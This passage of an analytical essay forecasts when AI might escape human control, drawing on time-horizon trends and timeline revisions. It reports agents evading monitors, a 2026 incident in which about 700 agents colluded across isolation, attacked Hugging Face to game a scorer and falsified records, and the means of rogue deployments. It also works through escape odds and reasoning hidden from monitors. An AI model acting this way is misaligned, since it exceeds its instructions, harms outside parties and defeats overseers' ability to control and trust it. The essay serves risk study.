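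To test whether the scores predict behaviour, Huang and colleagues put the 13 models through 400 simulated cases in which an agent could do harm and hide it from a monitor, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful goal and the monitor missed it. The models' total scores correlated at 0.84 with their average failure rates, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. The correlation for individual scenarios was weaker, at 0.57.

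The prompts pushed the models towards harm. In one case, the instructions told the agent to keep a secret copy of a dangerous file it was supposed to destroy. Failures in such cases show that a model will go along with a harmful plan and can carry it out, but not that it would think of one itself. The long simulations also tested models only with reasoning on, so they don't show whether reasoning made complete failures more common.

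Reasoning ability also can't explain all the differences between models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, which the researchers attribute to Gemini being more willing to evade monitoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising its situation but much less willing to act on it. Models that can reason equally far may therefore pose quite different risks.

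### Whether many agents can replace one

A group of agents might get through a long plan even if no single agent could. One of Harth's readers said that people can also take only a limited number of steps without mistakes unless they have paper, a whiteboard or someone to talk to.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway.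 The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. One handed its work to a successor with a larger budget, which then gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. In these ways, a project could continue after any one agent reached the limits of its run.

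However, each of these agents could manage many steps on its own, and their individual transcripts were extremely long. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%. The incident shows that cooperation extends what capable agents can do, but leaves open whether it can make up for short reasoning.

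The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. They had a general method of producing the answers within hours, but they spent days trying to get around that check, which, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put in place. Having more agents produced more ideas and experiments, but it didn't correct an assumption that almost all of them had accepted. Copies of a model are likely to share its blind spots, much as repeated attempts at a puzzle can produce the same wrong move.

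Each agent added to a secret plan also makes discovery more likely. If each of 700 agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the plan away, independently of the others, the plan would stay secret only about half the time.

### Unauthorised action and lasting loss of control

The attack shows that agents will knowingly exceed their instructions, cooperate in doing so and harm an outside company. This can happen when a model pursues a narrow goal too hard, even if it has no long-term plan against humanity. Forecasters who expect danger only from systems capable of ten-year projects would therefore miss this kind of harm.

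For loss of control to be lasting, people must also be unable to regain control without extreme sacrifice. The agents' main message board became less active after many of their runs ended on 12 July, and Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to fool an automated scorer. The investigation covered too short a period to show how hard it was to regain control. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and still had access to parts of its own systems after 13 July.

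A few months earlier, METR had considered a more deliberate version of this danger. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR examined the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected the robustness they could achieve to increase substantially in the following months. METR's access depended on the companies' goodwill, because any of them could have left the exercise silently.

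Keeping a rogue deployment going is therefore a different task from starting one. To survive, the deployment has to deal with people who are looking for it and who change their methods when they find something. How hard that is depends as much on the defenders as on how long the attackers reason.

### When there is no second attempt

A 50% time horizon is a poor guide to whether such a plan would succeed, because developers can reset a failed test and run it again. But if an escape attempt exposes the system, its operators may shut it down, change its training or watch its successors more closely.

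Suppose a model has a 60% chance of completing AISI's 32 steps, and each step carries a 2% chance of alerting a defender. It would get through all 32 undetected about 52% of the time, so its overall chance of success would fall to about 31%. Retrying helps the model in the simulation, but here it would also increase the risk of detection. If the model needed four attempts at each step, each with the same 2% risk, it would have to avoid notice 128 times, and its chance of doing so would be under 8%.

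Under the compounding formulas, a model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours has a 99% horizon of between 1 and 20 minutes. Models could be dangerous before they reach 99% reliability, though. A system might make an attempt with poor odds because it misjudged them or expected to be replaced anyway. If there are 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63%. How much reliability is dangerous therefore depends on the number of attempts and on whether people learn from the failures.

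A system may also be able to practice parts of a plan by testing ideas where nobody is watching, and it could save the irreversible step for the end. The number of steps that expose the plan or can't be undone would then matter more than the plan's total length.

### Reasoning that people can't read

Oversight is easier when a model has to write out a plan in order to follow it. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct why agents joined the attack because about 1,300 transcripts contained the agents' written reasoning. The agents had often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Without that reasoning, the investigators might have concluded from the agents' actions that the agents wanted to steal answers.

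METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also relied on written reasoning. METR checked the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on tests and found none. The assessment also depended on OpenAI's assurance that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR called its evidence on this point weak.

A model that can plan further without writing would leave less for a monitor to read. Ward and colleagues measured a horizon of roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5 without written reasoning, which bears on secret planning in a way that METR's much longer horizons don't. Three minutes seems too short to plan a whole escape, but it may be enough to decide to leave something out of a report. A model could also spread a plan over many short decisions that each look harmless in writing.

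Written reasoning protects people only if it is honest and somebody reads it. Agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, though the only cases the investigators saw were small tests that were easy to spot. There was so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

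### A threshold in hours but not in steps

No source gives a defensible number of reasoning steps at which AI becomes able to escape human control. Harth's figure of 1,000 illustrates a jump and isn't a measurement, and AISI's 32 steps describe one undefended network. The scores in the study by Huang and colleagues aren't expressed in any unit of length.

METR has come closest to estimating this threshold, but it measures tasks by the hours they take people, not by a model's reasoning steps. In late 2025, it judged that being able to complete 20-hour tasks half the time would not be enough for a model to pose a catastrophic risk through automated research or rogue replication. One reason was that the tasks such a model could complete 80% of the time would probably be only about a quarter as long, so it would still fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. Agents also usually do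 worse in messy real situations than on tests. METR based its judgement on experience with earlier models, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published version.

The judgement also implies only a lower limit: 20 hours is too little for those two routes, but it's unclear whether 40 hours or 4,000 would be enough. METR's pessimistic projection was that OpenAI's models would reach a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, measured on METR's newer tasks, had passed that figure by May and may already have passed 20 hours. But time horizons on software tasks don't measure how well a system would hold out against people trying to stop it.

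## What each growth rate implies for dates

A forecaster needs a growth rate to turn a number of reasoning steps into a date. In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, Harth guessed that the best models of February 2025 were at 4 steps and used a jump to 1,000 only as an example. The dates below are therefore illustrations rather than forecasts.

Going from 4 steps to 1,000 takes about eight doublings:

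log₂(1,000 ÷ 4) ≈ 7.97

The table shows when models would reach the threshold at several growth rates, starting from mid-February 2025. METR's doubling time is 89 days for models since 2024 and nearly seven months for the whole period since 2019. The last column uses a threshold 100 times higher.

| Growth in steps | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days | January 2027 | September 2028 |
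| Doubling every four months | October 2027 | December 2029 |
| First doubling in four months, each later one 10% shorter | January 2027 | September 2027 |
| Doubling every seven months | October 2029 | August 2033 |
| Doubling every year | early 2033 | September 2039 |
| One more step a month | 2108 | in about 8,300 years |

If models gained one reasoning step a month, they would take 83 years to reach 1,000. Harth's own estimate of about fifteen years requires much faster growth, such as a doubling every 23 months.

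The higher threshold adds only 6.6 doublings, which delay the date by a little over two years at four months each. A doubling time of seven months instead of four delays the 1,000-step date by about as much. So if growth is exponential, a forecaster can be wrong about the threshold by a factor of 100 and still miss the date by just a few years, but needs a good estimate of the growth rate. If models gain a fixed number of steps each month, the forecaster needs good estimates of both the threshold and the growth rate.

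These dates assume that human working time rises in proportion to the number of steps. If it rises with the square of that number, a model whose time horizon doubled every four months would reach 1,000 steps in June 2030 rather than October 2027. The kind of step also matters. In 2025, GPT-5 managed more than 2,000 steps in Sinha and colleagues' addition test, but that didn't make it capable of escaping human control.

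### Forecasts built on time horizons

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has twice revised his probability that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. It was about 25% at the start of 2025. That August he cut it to about 15%, for reasons he gave in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025). By March 2026, he had raised it to about 26%.

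The cut came after GPT-5's 50% time horizon turned out to be less than half the eight hours that Greenblatt had thought models might reach by August 2025. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days, which put an 80% horizon of one month four years away. He then allowed roughly two more years for AI to automate research engineering, and between three months and a year and a half for it to automate the rest of AI research. More than a third of the total wait therefore came from his judgement about what happens after the 80% horizon reaches one month.

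Between November 2025 and February 2026, new coding models from Anthropic and OpenAI beat his expectations twice in a row. He had also expected 50% horizons to be four times as long on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's tasks, but found they were about 20 times as long. According to Redwood Research, his median for AI R&D parity is early 2031. He uses that term for the point at which a leading AI company would do better to fire everyone who works on AI research than to go back to the AI systems of 2020.

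The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has also moved its dates in both directions. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027* in the single year they thought most likely for AGI, although their medians were later. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought that median forward to mid-2028.

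Kokotajlo changed two numbers in his horizon model. He shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one. With steady four-month doublings, the lower requirement alone would make the automated coder arrive only about six months sooner.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become less comfortable with this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they admitted that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They subtract 1 before extrapolating, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. A rise in uplift from 1.5 to 2 therefore counts as a doubling of AI's contribution. Their forecast dates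 became only slightly earlier.

### The revisions of November 2026

Much larger changes followed on 10 November, five days after METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks with access to the company's internal data and employees, and found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, on the company's version of Epoch's capabilities index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

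The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4 times. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. In his reply, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

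Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Unless developers or governments deliberately slow development, all of them now expect that by some point in 2027 there will be a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this an even chance of happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

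They reached the new date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
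| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The simple extrapolations in the first four rows don't use time horizons. They rely heavily on recent data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

Other forecasters moved less. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, had already moved his most likely year for self-improving AI from 2028 to 2027, as NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reported in October.

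Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. But underestimating progress over 18 months doesn't show how inaccurate a forecast for the 2030s is.

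These milestones are different from loss of control. A company could have an automated coder or a superhuman researcher and still be able to shut down every model, and it could lose control of a less capable system through carelessness. Very few forecasters put a date on loss of control. A post by thezvi quotes Lifland as very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Lifland didn't give a probability, and readers disagreed about whether no longer being "in control" meant human extinction or something milder. The same post reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers a takeover by AI systems possible within 6 to 12 months.

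### What could bend the trend

The November revisions depend on AI speeding up AI research, which would shorten each remaining doubling. If six doublings remain, they would take two years at four months each, or one year at twice that pace.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. A model's capability depends on the computing power used for training and on better methods, which make the same computing power go further. If the growth in computing power hasn't changed, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, then

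research speed = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

A company needs four to nine times the labour to make research two to three times as fast with the same computing power. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that ten times the labour is needed today. Anthropic's staff informally reported an average of about twelve. If better models speed up researchers further, progress could compound.

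By the same formula, ten times the labour makes research only about three times as fast if computing power for experiments stays the same, so a shortage of computing power could hold progress back. Greenblatt expects growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years, because of limits on chip production or investment, and he already saw signs of a shortage of memory chips. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks.

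The cost of running models could also slow the trend. If each doubling of the time horizon came to need eight times the computing power, as Greenblatt has suggested it might, eight doublings would raise the cost relative to a person's wages about 65,000-fold. At the rates Epoch AI estimates, falling prices would offset only a factor of 70 to 450 between February 2025 and October 2027. Models might still reach the longer horizon in a test, but hardly anyone could afford to use them for tasks that long.

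Progress on tests may also carry over poorly to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark-based estimates with records of how often models succeed at tasks inside AI companies. He puts the 80% horizon on this work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear or impossible requests. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds the task lengths in AI 2027 more than 100 times too long for real research work. Lifland and colleagues assess a different part of that scenario, the speed-up of AI research, and put it five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

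If the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons stayed at a factor of 33, real work would reach any given threshold only about 20 months after the benchmarks, because 33 is about five doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If he is right, real work has a longer doubling time, which would delay any threshold on real work by years. His data cover a few months at one company and depend on his adjustments.

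Results from TasteVal, a test of research taste, are similarly mixed. The test, one of the reasons Clark changed his date, had 20 models choose experiments for eight problems from AI development. According to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), the leading models' efficiency at using computing power for experiments had doubled every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results had doubled only every 14.6 months. Eight doublings take two years at the faster rate and almost ten at the slower one. The problems were also quick and easy to check, and the models didn't have to decide which problems were worth working on.

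The pauses of 2026 have been too short to change the trend much. Axios reported that OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and the Associated Press reported a wider pause in September. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. A single pause delays progress by roughly its own length, but a lasting limit on the pace would delay it far more because it would lengthen every doubling. Most of the forecasts above leave out such a limit. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Greenblatt mostly ignores aggressive government action.

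### What to track besides the headline horizon

METR's headline horizon doesn't account for opposition. So the most useful measurements for forecasting loss of control would be how long a group of unauthorised agents could keep running while defenders looked for it, and how often the agents completed steps they couldn't retry. METR's judgement that small rogue deployments were plausible but not robust is a start, but it isn't a number that researchers can plot over time.

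Performance on real work needs to be tracked separately over time. OpenAI has published success rates by task length for successive months, and Google has published them for one period, but Anthropic hasn't released comparable detail. Such records would show whether the gap Naam describes is growing. They would be even more useful if they separated easily checked tasks from those that depend on judgement, and gave the cost of each success relative to a person's wages.

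Forecasters also need information about unreleased models. thezvi notes that with public models alone, Anthropic's recent progress could look like a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate afterwards. The faster trend became clear only when METR included internal models. A forecaster who follows only public releases may notice an acceleration months late.

The share of progress that comes from AI itself can change the growth rate, so it is worth tracking separately. Anthropic's threshold for this is met when the company expects or observes progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has said that it may imminently meet this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic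 risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

OpenAI has proposed another measure, the perplexity of its base models, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before any training in reasoning. Unlike time horizons, perplexity can be measured without ever longer tasks. But it mostly tracks what Harth calls thought generation, so it could improve steadily while long reasoning didn't, or the reverse.

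Forecasters should also track models' time horizon when they work without written reasoning, because two models with the same headline horizon can differ greatly in how much they could plan without writing anything their operators could read.
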